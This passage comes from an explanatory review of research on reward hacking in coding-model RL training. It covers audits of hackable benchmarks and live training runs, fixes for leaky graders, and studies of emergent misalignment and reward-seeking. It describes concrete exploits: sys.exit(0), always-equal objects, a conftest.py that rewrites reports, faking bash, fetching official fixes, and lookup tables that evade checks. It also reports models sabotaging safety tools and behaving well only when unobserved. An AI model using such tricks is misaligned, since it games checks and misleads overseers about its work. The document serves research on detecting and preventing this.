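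Developers who want to rely on a hack being rare would also have to measure how often it occurs. To be reasonably confident that it occurs less than once in a million answers, they would need about three million answers without one, and they would have to know what to look for. In a later study, EleutherAI tried to estimate low rates with fewer samples. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits instead of using RL, and at the first checkpoint, about 10,000 answers contained just two exploits. The researchers began the model's reasoning with a few words that led towards an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself.

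Early in training, the estimates were too low by a factor of several hundred to 100,000. EleutherAI found out why by reading the model's reasoning. Of the 56 exploits at one early checkpoint, 35 came from reasoning that never mentioned cheating, bypassing or anything similar. The model had apparently found them by accident while trying to solve the problem. Most of its exploits began to look deliberate only later in training.

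## Audited coding tasks: how many accept wrong solutions, and how often models use this

Nobody had planted the flaws in Zhang's runs, but the problems required only a short function. Developers also train coding models on whole software projects, where the model reads a bug report, edits the code and earns a reward if the project's tests pass. To learn how many of these tasks accept a wrong solution, researchers have to try to get wrong solutions past the tests.

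### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tried to exploit 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bugs from real Python projects. Each task has a bug report, the fix the project's developers adopted, and the tests they wrote for it. Many training environments have the same form, though SWE-bench Verified is not itself a training set.

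Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without properly fixing the bug. The model had three rounds, and in the later ones it could see why its earlier patches had failed. Of the 127 patches that Rajan ran, 25 passed, and they covered 14 of the 49 tasks.

A passing patch isn't necessarily wrong, because a model that sets out to write a bad fix sometimes writes a good one. Rajan therefore ran the patches alongside the real fix and looked for inputs on which the two behaved differently. One task concerned Django, a framework for building websites, which mishandled binary data from a PostgreSQL database. The data arrives in a Python format called a memoryview, and three patches for it passed:

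- One returned the word "memoryview" whatever the data was, which was evidently all the test checked.
- Another treated the data as text, which causes an error if the data isn't valid text.
- The last converted the data by a slightly different method from the real fix, but always with the same result, so it was a correct solution.

The patch that returns a fixed word is special-casing, as in the Roman numeral task. A more blatant patch, for the astronomy library Astropy, checked whether either of two named tests was calling the code and changed its behaviour only if one was.

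Seven of the 25 patches were equivalent to the real fix, and three of the 14 tasks had no other passing patch. That leaves 11 hackable tasks out of 49, or 22.4%. The rate in Rajan's first version, in June, was 28.5%. The 22.4% figure still includes three tasks with only borderline patches, such as one that fixed the exact case in the bug report but not closely related ones. Without those three, the rate is 16%.

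The same correction applies to Rajan's smaller audit of R2E-Gym. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built more than 8,100 training tasks from bugs in the histories of Python projects and used a model to write the bug reports. In June, Rajan counted four hackable tasks out of 16, or 25%. But on one of the four, every passing patch was equivalent to the real fix, so the rate is at most 19%.

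### Stronger attackers find more flaws

With a stronger model as the attacker, Rajan found accepted wrong patches for 57.8% of the SWE-bench tasks. When the stronger model wasn't shown part of the real fix, the rate was 32.0%. (Neither percentage is a whole number of tasks out of 49, so Rajan probably calculated them over different numbers of tasks.)

Part of the fix probably helps an attacker work out what the tests check. A policy in training doesn't normally see the fix, so 32.0% is the better guide to what it could exploit. But the sample is small and comes from only two projects, so the difference between 22.4% and 32.0% could easily be due to chance.

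The number of flawed tasks an audit finds also depends on how hard the auditors try. Of the 14 tasks in Rajan's June count, nine accepted a wrong patch in the first round, and the other five did so only in the second or third.

Attacks on terminal tasks, in which a model works by typing commands into a computer, also depend heavily on the attacker. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to pass 1,968 of these tasks without doing the work. The models couldn't see the grader's code. They passed 4,848 times, and a model acting as judge classed 75% of those passes as hacks. The hacks covered 323 tasks, or 16%. The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

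One hackable task can contain several flaws. For example, one task required a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions, and the models found three unrelated ways to fake it. The simplest was to replace the program that reports the resolutions with a script that prints the expected answer. The 16% is the share of tasks with at least one known flaw, so there are more flaws than hackable tasks.

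In October, an overlapping team, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), reported the same number of hacks in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* but counted 409 of 1,860 tasks as hackable, or 22%. They don't explain the increase, which is all in the Terminal-Bench family of benchmarks. The count there rose from 85 to 171, perhaps because these benchmarks share tasks and the two papers handled duplicates differently.

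Zeng and colleagues also compared three attackers on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three attempts per task:

| Attacker | Tasks hacked without seeing the grader's code | Tasks hacked after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87% | 100% |

Every row covers the same tasks with the same flaws, so a task that one attacker fails to hack may still be hackable by a better one. Any figure for hackable tasks is a minimum that depends on the attacker's ability, information and number of attempts.

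As with the surge in CVEs, a stronger attacker finds more flaws, so the rate of exploitation per known flaw can fall even though training hasn't changed. The researchers also told these attackers to cheat, so the attackers' success shows which flaws a policy could exploit, but not whether it would exploit them when asked to do the task properly.

### How often accepted solutions are wrong

To measure how often models exploit tests that accept wrong solutions, Rajan examined solutions from the *SWE-smith* training set, written by a model that had only been asked to fix bugs. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) created the bugs by damaging working code in 128 Python projects, then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to fix them. They kept the attempts that passed the tests, about 36% of 17,906, and used 5,016 of these to fine-tune smaller models.

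Rajan checked 873 of the accepted solutions. In 19.4% of them, the repaired code behaved differently from the reference on a case that the bug report describes. On review, about 60 of the 873 (6.9%) counted as wrong fixes.

The gap between the two figures is plausible because a bug report can leave details open, and a solution may fill them in differently from the reference solution without being wrong. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which reviewers could confirm as incorrect only 28.6% of the patches that behaved differently from the real fix.

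Rajan's rates for two other collections of accepted solutions were lower, at 5.4% for R2E-Gym and 2.3% for Open-SWE-Traces.

These rates are per solution, not per flaw. Nobody knows how many flaws there are in the tasks that the 873 solutions were written for, or how many of those flaws no solution exploited.

These rates also cover only attempts that passed, because Yang and colleagues had already discarded the ones that failed. If 36% of attempts pass and 6.9% of those are wrong, about 2.5% of all attempts pass with a wrong fix. This estimate is rough because Yang and colleagues kept at most three solutions per task, which removed many solutions to the easier tasks.

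The figures also don't come from a full RL run. Rewards didn't change Claude's behaviour between attempts, so the figures can't show whether training would make wrong fixes more common. They are closer to a baseline for the share of rewarded answers that might be wrong before training reinforces any of them. Finding out how that share changes requires auditing the flaws a policy encounters during a live training run.

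Fine-tuning on accepted solutions can still teach a model to cheat, as it did in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment. But those cheats relied on a few tricks that worked on every puzzle, whereas wrong fixes for 60 different bugs may share no pattern that a model could learn.

Yao and colleagues more directly compare the flaws that exist in SWE-bench Verified with the ones models use. They had GPT-5.6 Sol try each of the 500 tasks twice, and 805 of the 1,000 attempts passed. A second model wrote new tests for requirements in the bug report and kept only those that the real fix passed. By this standard, 61 of the 805 passes, or 7.6%, were wrong. Even if all 61 were on different tasks, only 12% of tasks would have had a wrong solution accepted. That is well below the 22.4% to 57.8% that Rajan's attackers could hack, though Rajan's two projects may not be typical of the other ten.

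The rate was much higher on some other benchmarks. Across all five that Yao and colleagues audited, 34.4% of the 4,487 solutions that passed the tests broke a requirement. The rate was 43.5% on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks whose creators wrote new tests to avoid this problem. Longer tasks probably have more requirements that a model can miss and the tests can fail to check.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate exploits

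A wrong solution can pass without being a deliberate hack. Two of Yao and colleagues' DeepSWE examples show the difference.

In one case, a model added a feature for assigning values to selected positions in a list. Its code wrote the new values straight into the original list, which gives the wrong result when someone assigns a list to itself in reverse order. The tests always used two separate lists. This looks like an ordinary oversight.

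In the other, a test checked that one compressed file was smaller than another. The model's code cut the end off the compressed data whenever it was too long, and included a comment about forcing it to be smaller. The file passed the test but was no longer a valid compressed file.

Rajan's 6.9% doesn't distinguish between models that misunderstood the bug, models that missed an unusual input, and models that wrote code only to satisfy the tests. All three should count when measuring how often weak tests reward bad work, but this makes the figure too high as a measure of how often models set out to exploit the tests.

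*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempt as deliberate exploitation only if the record shows a specific way around the task or its grader, evidence that the model knowingly chose it, and a connection to the grade. The paper treats other undeserved passes as weaknesses in the grader. For example, one model claimed to have read facts on a web page that its tools had not returned, but nothing showed that the claim was aimed at the grader.

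They applied this standard to 3,810 passing attempts at five benchmarks. The split varied enormously on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Tasks passed | Deliberate exploit | Other undeserved pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 4 |

Combining the last two columns would give GPT-5.1 Codex a rate of 30%, nearly all of it without evidence of cheating, and GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 70%, nearly all of it deliberate. Across the five benchmarks, the most common trick was to look up the official fix in the project's version history, which the task's creators had left accessible.

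The table isn't a fair ranking of the models, because Luo and colleagues didn't ensure that each had the same access to the version history or the internet. Intent is also hard to judge from a log. Two of the researchers independently sorted 39 attempts into legitimate passes, deliberate exploits and other undeserved passes, and agreed on 31.

### What repair does to later attacks

Lyu and colleagues found that blocking one exploit at a time did little to protect a judge with several flaws. Zhong and colleagues automated a longer process. One model attacks the task, a second changes the grader to block whatever worked, and a third tries to solve the task honestly, to check that the new grader still accepts a real solution. These steps repeat until the attacker fails or the process reaches the limit on rounds.

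On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, repairing the graders cut the success rate of a stronger attacker, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 39% of attempts to 17%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%.

The results were better on KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics processors and every task in the tested set uses the same grader. The success rate of Gemini's attacks fell from 76% to 0%. But the repaired grader also rejected every honest solution in the final test. To save time, the researchers had checked each repair against a single reference solution, which didn't use the same method as most honest solutions. After they relaxed two of the new defences, 98% of Gemini's honest attempts passed and its attacks still failed.

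AI-written repairs can also make a more basic error, which is to reject correct solutions. In the June version of Rajan's audit, a model wrote tests to block the known exploits, and 65 of 105 rejected the project's own fix.

Zeng and colleagues added a step before the attacks begin, moving the grader to a separate computing environment that the model can't alter and copying across only the files the grader needs to check. On their 102 tasks, this step and up to 15 rounds of repair reduced the share that Claude Opus 5 could hack from 87% to 18%. Honest solutions passed about as often as before. But Opus 5 hacked 72% of the tasks when it could read the new grader's code.

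One Astropy task shows why so many rounds were necessary. The attacker disabled a function that the tests used to compare numbers. The fixer wrote a replacement, which the attacker overwrote. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early. Opus 5 eventually failed in all three of its attempts on the repaired version, even though it could see the grader's code.

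Across three benchmarks, Opus 5 could originally hack 295 tasks without seeing the grader's code. After repair, 201 of them (68%) withstood three new attempts. Three failed attempts are weak evidence that a task is safe. If Opus 5 could exploit a remaining flaw on one attempt in ten, it would fail three times in a row 73% of the time. At that rate, an RL run with 64 attempts at the same task would almost certainly include a successful exploit, provided the model being trained tried the exploit as often as an attacker told to cheat. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of their repairs on RL training to future work.

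## One large training run: 147 environments audited while the model learned

In the audits of SWE-bench and terminal tasks, models attacked the graders outside training. A live training run gives more direct evidence, because it shows which flaws the policy uses while rewards are changing its behaviour. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes one such run in detail. The company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others as specialists, and they all receive the same reward for the team's result. The run covered 147 environments, with tasks that ranged from fixing bugs to writing a C compiler and betting on cricket.

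### How the audits worked

The developers checked the environments before training, then audited the rollouts every one to three days during it. Each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions, where a session is in effect one rollout by a team. They ran four kinds of check:

- Some rules should hold in every session, for example that it has only one final result.
- The share of sessions lost to crashes should be low.
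- Certain commands suggest a hack, such as reading the grader's files or downloading code from a hosting site.
- Some scores are suspicious. If many sessions end on exactly the same score, a constant answer is usually earning it. The developers also rebuilt the three best submissions in each environment from their edit histories, to see what the programs really did.

They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it. The checks are good at catching hacks that score very high or leave an obvious trace, but they could easily have missed one that earned a middling score by an unfamiliar method.

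Over the run, the developers merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories (the code projects that hold the environments). Many of the fixes had nothing to do with hacking:

| Problem | Repositories with a fix |
|---|---|
| Feedback, metadata or error messages leaked some of the reference answer | 60 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| A program meant to be written from scratch could rely on an existing one | 15 |
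| The solution was recoverable from files, version history or the network | 14 |
| The reward rules paid for the wrong behaviour | 11 |
| A stored table of answers could pass | 2 |
| Crashes or technical limits ended sessions | 49 |
| The grading was wrong or the task was broken | 34 |

Zarov and colleagues class the first six rows as reward hacks. A repository can appear in several rows, so we know only that between 60 and 114 repositories had at least one fix for a reward hack.

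### Flaws fixed and flaws used

The figure of 60 counts environments that showed the model some form of the reference answer, which could be very little, and the model didn't necessarily exploit all of them. In SWE-rebench V2, a public set of bug-fixing tasks, every failed submission came back with a list of the hidden tests and whether each had passed. The test names can hint at what the tests check, but they don't give the solution. Zarov and colleagues don't say in how many of the 60 environments the policy gained anything from the leak. If each environment has its own repository, 41% of the 147 environments had this flaw, but that isn't an exploitation rate.

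Other numbers in their account also measure flaws rather than exploitation. In one public coding environment, 519 of 2,698 tasks (19%) had a serious leak because the finished implementation was on another branch of the project's version history. The model did not necessarily exploit the leak in all of those tasks.

The developers found another flaw by working through a scoring formula. In a cryptography environment, a program had to accept valid test cases and reject invalid ones. The grader multiplied the share of valid cases it got right, *v*, by the share of invalid cases it got right, *w*. A program that accepts everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, but one that guesses at random scores ½ × ½, or a quarter of the credit. The developers simulated random guessing and estimated that it would score about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial but genuine implementation. They don't mention any session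 that did this. A better formula is *v* + *w* − 1, which gives zero both to constant answers and to random guessing.

Use is clear in a handful of environments where the developers counted sessions or examined the winning programs:

| Task | What the policy did | How often | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes (OpenSWE) | Fetched the project or its published fix from GitHub | 24 of 66 sessions | 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the rest |
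| Bug fixes (SWE-rebench V2) | Fetched code over the network | 11 of the 19 sessions with full marks | 1.0 |
| WebAssembly interpreter | Reported an error for every program | 53 of 225 sessions ended on this score | 28.74, or 75% of the best honest score |
| Graphics driver | Rejected every shader (a small graphics program) | The three best sessions | 0.71 to 0.76, against an honest best of 0.37 |
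| C compiler | Stored a table of answers | One agent | 1,247, against an honest best of 289 |

In the OpenSWE audit, the 36% of sessions that fetched the published code received about 87% of the reward. Those 24 sessions averaged 0.58 each, for a total of about 13.9, while the other 42 averaged 0.05, for a total of about 2.1. Some of the sessions that fetched the code might have solved the task anyway, but it's hard to see how that could explain a more than tenfold difference in average reward.

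The 53 interpreter sessions are less clear. Most of the test programs were supposed to produce an error, so an interpreter that always reports one gets most of them right. An honest team that ran out of time could have submitted an interpreter that failed on everything and received the same score. The grader rewarded a useless program in all 53 cases, but the score doesn't show how many teams intended to exploit the grader.

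The compiler case leaves much less doubt. The task was to write a C compiler, and the agent could see the test programs. It could also run gcc, a standard C compiler, because the finished product needed gcc for its last steps. To catch stored answers, the environment also tested each submission on copies of the programs with different variable names and spacing. One agent ran gcc on the visible programs and saved the results in a table. It looked up each program by a fingerprint computed after replacing all names with a placeholder and removing comments and spacing, so the alterations made no difference. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored more than four times as much as the best honest compiler. This is the same idea as the special-cased Roman numeral function, with an extra step to get past the check for stored answers.

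It isn't clear whether the policy hacked the cricket environment. Its bets won 61.8% of the time, compared with the 57.5% that a well-calibrated market would predict. The developers think it may have remembered the results of real matches from its earlier training on text. If so, removing files from the environment won't fix the leak, because the results are stored in the model.

These figures can't give an exploitation rate for the whole run, because the developers chose them to illustrate kinds of hack, and 66 or 225 sessions is a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands in an audit round. They show that training heavily exploited at least some of this run's flaws, but not what share of the flaws it exploited.

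### Closing one route

OpenSWE originally contained each project's full version history, including changes made after the bug, so a single command could show the official fix. The developers then removed everything later than the task's starting point. In a later audit, more than a third of the sessions were getting the fix from GitHub.

Cutting off the network would have broken the many tasks that need to download packages, so the developers wrote rules for which sites, paths and kinds of request to allow. Even ordinary package registries were a problem. For tasks in the Go programming language, the public registry serves later versions of the project the model is supposed to repair, and copies of it under other owners' names. The rules have to block all of those before allowing anything else from the registry.

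Other developers describe almost the same sequence. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) covers an 80-billion-parameter coding model trained on real software bugs. Its developers first removed the links, branches and tags that could lead to later versions of the code. In the later stages of RL, the model reconnected the project to GitHub or downloaded a fresh copy. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a training framework, lists four routes to the reference code in one coding run: version history, command-line downloads, the Python package installer and Python's own networking tools. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the electronics company Xiaomi on its own models, gives an example of the installer route. A model asked to repair a bug in the testing tool pytest installed a newer release and read the corrected code.

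In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, blocking one way to fool a judge let an unrelated phrase take its place. Such displacement is probably easier in the coding runs. A policy that has earned reward by finding the official fix in the version history may have learned that a fix exists and is worth looking for, rather than just one command for finding it. Closing the version history leaves that tendency in place, and the policy could still try many ways to download the fix.

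So a fix aimed at one command doesn't work for long. The Qwen developers next blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git" or "curl". They inspected rollouts by hand and report that this effectively eliminated the hacking. As described, though, the rule wouldn't stop the pytest example, because installing a newer release doesn't require a repository link.

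Zarov and colleagues advise closing "the property, not the symptom". For the compiler, that means testing with newly generated programs, since the agent's table can't contain answers to programs that didn't exist when the agent wrote it. An intermediate repair, which also altered constants and added redundant brackets, made the stored table miss 98.6% of the programs, but a better fingerprint might get around that too. In another environment, the task was to write a database server in Rust, and one submission was a Rust program that just started a Python server. The developers now check the source code and the build for anything that could start any other program.

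Stricter checks can also cause problems. The developers merged fixes in 23 repositories for faults that included rejecting honest builds and hiding results from the model. They warn that wrongly scoring a session zero is worse than losing it. A lost session can be repeated, but training treats the zero as a genuine failure and discourages whatever the model did.

### The policy as auditor

Another of their lessons is that running the policy was the most thorough audit. They had reviewed the environments before training, yet they first noticed many of the kinds of problem in their list in rollouts. The Q\*bert bug was found in the same way. A count of how many flaws each method found first would better support the lesson, but they don't give one.

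It is also harder to calculate a per-flaw rate from such a run when developers discover flaws because the policy is using them. Those flaws have already been exploited when they join the list of known flaws, while unused flaws that nobody has noticed stay off it. So even if Zarov and colleagues had recorded, for all 305 fixes, whether the policy had used the flaw, dividing the used flaws by the known ones would overstate the share of flaws that training exploits. The problem is milder for software, because people other than attackers report most of its known vulnerabilities.

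### Rates from three other developers

In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a per-attempt rate for one environment. They trained 27-billion-parameter models on a mixture of tasks, including CodeWorld, in which the model adds a complete feature to an existing project. Copies of the finished code remained in build folders, package archives and caches. In one early run, the model used these copies in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts, and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward.

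At most about 16% of rollouts earned a reward honestly. Rewarded hacks made up no more than 12.33% of all rollouts and 42.84% of rewarded ones, so at most about 29% of rollouts (12.33 / 0.4284) earned any reward. The CodeWorld tasks were very hard, and in preliminary tests a similar model had failed all eight attempts at 83% of them. As in the experiments with judges and planted loopholes, hacking was common where honest attempts rarely earned a reward.

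The 42.84% matters more for training than the 12.33%, because it is the share of copies among the successes the model was learning from. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaked code and protected the tests from changes. They don't give a rate for afterwards, so the repair's effect is unknown.

The Qwen developers compared training with and without their blocker by score on SWE-bench Verified, which counts both solved and copied tasks. Their later report, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), separates the two. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of passes obtained by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate of clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Both rates improved after the developers introduced two measures together: a model that filtered out training tasks whose instructions were unclear or didn't match their tests, and a system that monitored the policy's actions during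 each rollout.

If both rates are shares of all attempts, the total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, even though the number of tasks the model solved honestly rose by half. Anyone who looked only at the total would have thought the repair had made the model worse. Before the changes, hacks made up 42% of passes, almost the same as in CodeWorld, though this is probably a coincidence because the tasks were so different.

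The same report measures how often an earlier model tried various shortcuts during training and how often those rollouts passed. The developers had already removed future changes from the version history and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it.

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the version history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
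| Tampering with the grading scripts | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix online | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| All rollouts | | 60.0% |

The most common shortcuts were associated with a lower pass rate than average, and only retrieving a copy was associated with a much higher one. The model may tamper mainly when it's stuck on a hard task, so this doesn't show that tampering lowers the chance of passing. But it does show that a policy can keep trying shortcuts that rarely earn reward. Some of the behaviour may also be innocent, since programmers often search a project's history to find out why the code is the way it is. A count of suspicious behaviour can therefore be several times higher than a count of successful hacks, even in the same rollouts.

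*The Verification Horizon* concludes that sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that graders have to keep changing as models improve. Its evidence supports the second claim better than the first, since repairs clearly mattered a great deal on these tasks. But exploitation didn't grow in Zhang's runs with MBPP's weak tests, so an imperfect objective isn't enough by itself, at least in runs of a few hundred steps.

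*MiMo-V2.6* reports the lowest rate during training, with confirmed hacks below 2% of rollouts for both sizes of the model. Before RL, the developers trained the model on past cases of hacking, rewritten so that the model noticed its mistake and returned to the task. They then had a separate AI agent attack the environments and fixed the flaws it found, repeating this until it couldn't exploit any of them. Each RL step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each, or about 25,000 rollouts, so a rate just under 2% would mean about 500 hacks a step.

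The policy still found some hacks in environments that a dedicated attacker had already given up on, which supports the point about the policy as auditor. But the 2% figure probably leaves out many hacks, because the grader that confirmed them during training looked for solutions taken from outside or leaked sources. In a separate comparison, policies trained without this grader added more and more workarounds to their code to get past the tests, such as hiding errors and loosening checks. The developers don't say whether they would count those as hacks. There was also no run with all the protections removed, so the rate without them is unknown.

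### Repairing the reward as well as the environment

Besides closing flaws, Xiaomi's developers set a rollout's reward to zero before calculating the update if their grader confirmed that it had used a leaked solution. Suppose that four of 16 attempts at a task pass honestly, one passes by hacking and the rest fail. Without the correction, the average reward is 5/16, and the hack's reward is about 0.69 above it. With the correction, the average is 4/16, and the hack's reward is 0.25 below it. The flaw is still there, but each hack the grader catches now makes further hacks less likely.

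The correction has to catch most uses to work. If a hack always passes the tests and the grader catches a share *d* of its uses, its average reward is 1 − *d*. As with Lyu and colleagues' patterns, training strengthens it whenever that is higher than the average reward in its group:

1 − *d* > average reward

To make the hack a losing strategy, the grader must catch just over 40% of uses when the average reward is 60%, and more than 95% when it is 5%. So detection has to be best on the hardest tasks, where a hack also offers the largest gain in reward. If the grader doesn't detect a kind of hack at all, *d* is zero, and training strengthens that hack as if there were no correction.

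*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on another coding model, describes leaving confirmed hacks out of the training data instead. This avoids reinforcing the hacks but doesn't discourage them, so the policy may keep trying them.

Sometimes developers also have to undo what the policy has learned. In Zhang and colleagues' run, an AI judge gave part of the reward for a set of office tasks, and it was too lenient about badly formatted commands, which the software rejected. At step 93, one rollout got full marks although the software had rejected 90 of its commands. Two steps later, every rollout on these tasks contained such errors, and soon the reward collapsed. The lenient grading let the errors spread, but the errors themselves earned nothing, so this wasn't a hack in the usual sense.

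They repaired the set-up three times, and each time they also went back to an earlier copy of the model:

- After the collapse at step 97, they returned to step 70 and subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each formatting error.
- When the problem came back at step 146, they returned to step 130 and shortened the rollouts.
- After another collapse at step 187, they returned to step 170 and made the first badly formatted command end the rollout with no reward.

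Training then remained stable until step 270. The last repair removed any chance of earning a reward after such an error, whereas the first two had only increased the penalty for these errors or given them less time to build up.

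## Leading labs' coding environments, and the hacking rates of released models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both seen hacking in their own training. In 2025 OpenAI's researchers described models that reasoned openly during training about faking a passing result, and Rogero reprints some of that reasoning. Anthropic has published two experiments in which it deliberately let a Claude model learn to hack, to see what else the model would learn.

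### Real environments, planted knowledge

For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic took coding environments from production RL, the training the company uses for the models it releases. These environments were vulnerable to three hacks, which Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, list for their own repeat of the experiment:

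- The model's program can call `sys.exit(0)`, which ends it with the code for success before the tests check anything.
- Its answer can be an object that counts as equal to anything a test compares it with.
- A file named `conftest.py` can change the test report so that every result reads "passed".

The researchers made sure the model knew about these hacks before RL began. In one version of the experiment, they described the hacks in the prompt. In the other, they first trained the model on invented documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that mentioned the hacks. The model then trained with RL on the coding tasks and learned to hack them.

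This shows that RL can reinforce a hack in environments that a leading company uses, but not how often that happens. An exploit's exposure rises with how often the policy tries it and how often the grader accepts it. The researchers raised both by telling the model about the hacks and using environments where the hacks worked. A per-target rate for Anthropic's production environments would require a sample drawn from all of them, including the sound ones, and a model that knew only what it had learned in ordinary training.

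The hacking may have depended on the planted knowledge. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to try hacks without the documents or a prompt. If that's right, many of the same flaws might have gone unexploited in an ordinary run, as the judges' flaws did in Lyu and colleagues' control runs.

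But a model could easily acquire such knowledge without anyone planting it. Golechha and colleagues point out that documents about reward hacking could end up in the text a model learns from before RL, and may already have done so.

### Repeating the experiment with open models

Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute used two sizes each of the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, and coding-contest problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. They first tried an easier set, but the harder one produced hacking more consistently.

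Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and the hints. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a varied set of hackable coding environments, some of which they built themselves.

| What the models knew about the hacks | Models that learned to hack |
|---|---|
| The prompt described them and said not to use them | 4 of 4 |
| About 70,000 training documents described them | 2 of 4 |
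| Both | 4 of 4 |
| Nothing (Kimi and GPT-OSS, in other environments) | 2 of 2 |

In the documents-only version, Golechha and colleagues trained each model twice. The two Olmo models learned to hack in both runs and the two GPT-OSS models in neither, so the per-target rate was four runs out of eight. The documents had taught the models what the hacks were, but mostly hadn't made the models more likely to use them before RL. The researchers also had to adjust the training to encourage more varied attempts, partly by giving the model more tries at each problem.

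GPT-OSS 120B failed to learn hacking after being given thousands of documents about it, yet it learned readily without any documents in Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. They had designed these environments to allow many kinds of hack, and ordered the tasks so that the model would encounter some early. The results probably differed because the hacks there were easier to find by chance, though the two teams' training methods also differed in other ways.

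One model can also exploit a flaw that another never finds. In a set of bug-fixing tasks, GPT-OSS learned to change the test settings so that every test was skipped. Kimi hacked other environments but never discovered a hack in this one. The researchers think this may be because Kimi started with a lower tendency to hack and because they had trouble finding good training settings for it.

In another environment, Yudelson and Ivanov had varied the tests so that no single trick would work on every task. Both models still found one that did, which was to replace `bash`, the program that ran the test commands, with a dummy that always reported success. Although this hack worked everywhere, it wasn't the most common one by the end of training, so a policy can discover a very general exploit and still use it only occasionally. Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have become the most common in a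 longer run.

The fractions in the table show how much the frequency of hacking varies with the model and what it knows, even when a working hack is always available. They don't estimate how often ordinary training goes wrong, because every environment had a flaw that the researchers knew about or had put there.

### Does learned hacking spread to other behaviour?

MacDiarmid and colleagues' main finding was that once their model had learned to hack coding tasks, it also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt systems that monitored it and sabotage safety research. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because the training never rewarded those behaviours. In one test, the team asked the model to help write code for the study itself, and it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, according to The Decoder.

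Further training on human ratings improved the model's behaviour in ordinary conversation but not in more complex tasks such as programming. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable worked better. The model still hacked, but it picked up less other bad behaviour. Rogero notes that nobody understands very well why this works.

The replications suggest that hacking doesn't always spread like this. If it did, a flaw in a few graders could damage a model's behaviour well outside the tasks they grade, which would matter a great deal for alignment.

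Golechha and colleagues averaged the rate of misbehaviour over six tests. Among the models that had learned to hack from documents alone, the averages ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. The model with the highest average framed a colleague 65% of the time in one test, which accounts for most of its 12.8%, and never misbehaved in two of the other five. Its average is also less striking because its control, a copy that went through the same RL with the hacks disabled, became slightly more likely to misbehave too.

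Yudelson and Ivanov ran the same six tests on their models and found scores near zero. The one exception was Kimi, which sometimes disrupted a monitor, but it had also done so before training. They also tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by telling a model partway through training that hacking was evil and that it must never hack. Hacking dropped for a while and then returned, and the model's behaviour elsewhere hardly changed.

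They suspect that the documents explain some of the difference. A model that has read thousands of articles about "reward hacking" may come to treat it as a single trait of a malicious character, and so take on the rest of that character when it learns to hack. The British experiment offers some support for this, because the documents alone raised the misbehaviour score of two of the four models before any RL. But the documents can't be the whole explanation, because most of the models that read no documents, and only had the hacks described in their prompts, also misbehaved more after RL, mainly in two of the tests.

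### A model trained on the worst environments

Anthropic's other experiment is *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), by Qi and colleagues. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines a reward-seeker as a model that does what it believes the grader rewards, even when its developers want something else.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude Opus, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst environments they could find. It cheated on many different benchmarks, but on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading, it did no worse than the regular Opus. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It misbehaved on those tests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

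Like the earlier study, this one can't supply a base rate, because the researchers deliberately looked for bad environments. But its findings affect how to interpret the rates that others measure. If a model cheats mainly where it detects a grader, a benchmark will show more cheating than the model does in everyday work. A test of its honesty could make it look more honest than it is. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI warn that a reward-seeker may do well on alignment tests simply because it expects those tests to reward good behaviour.

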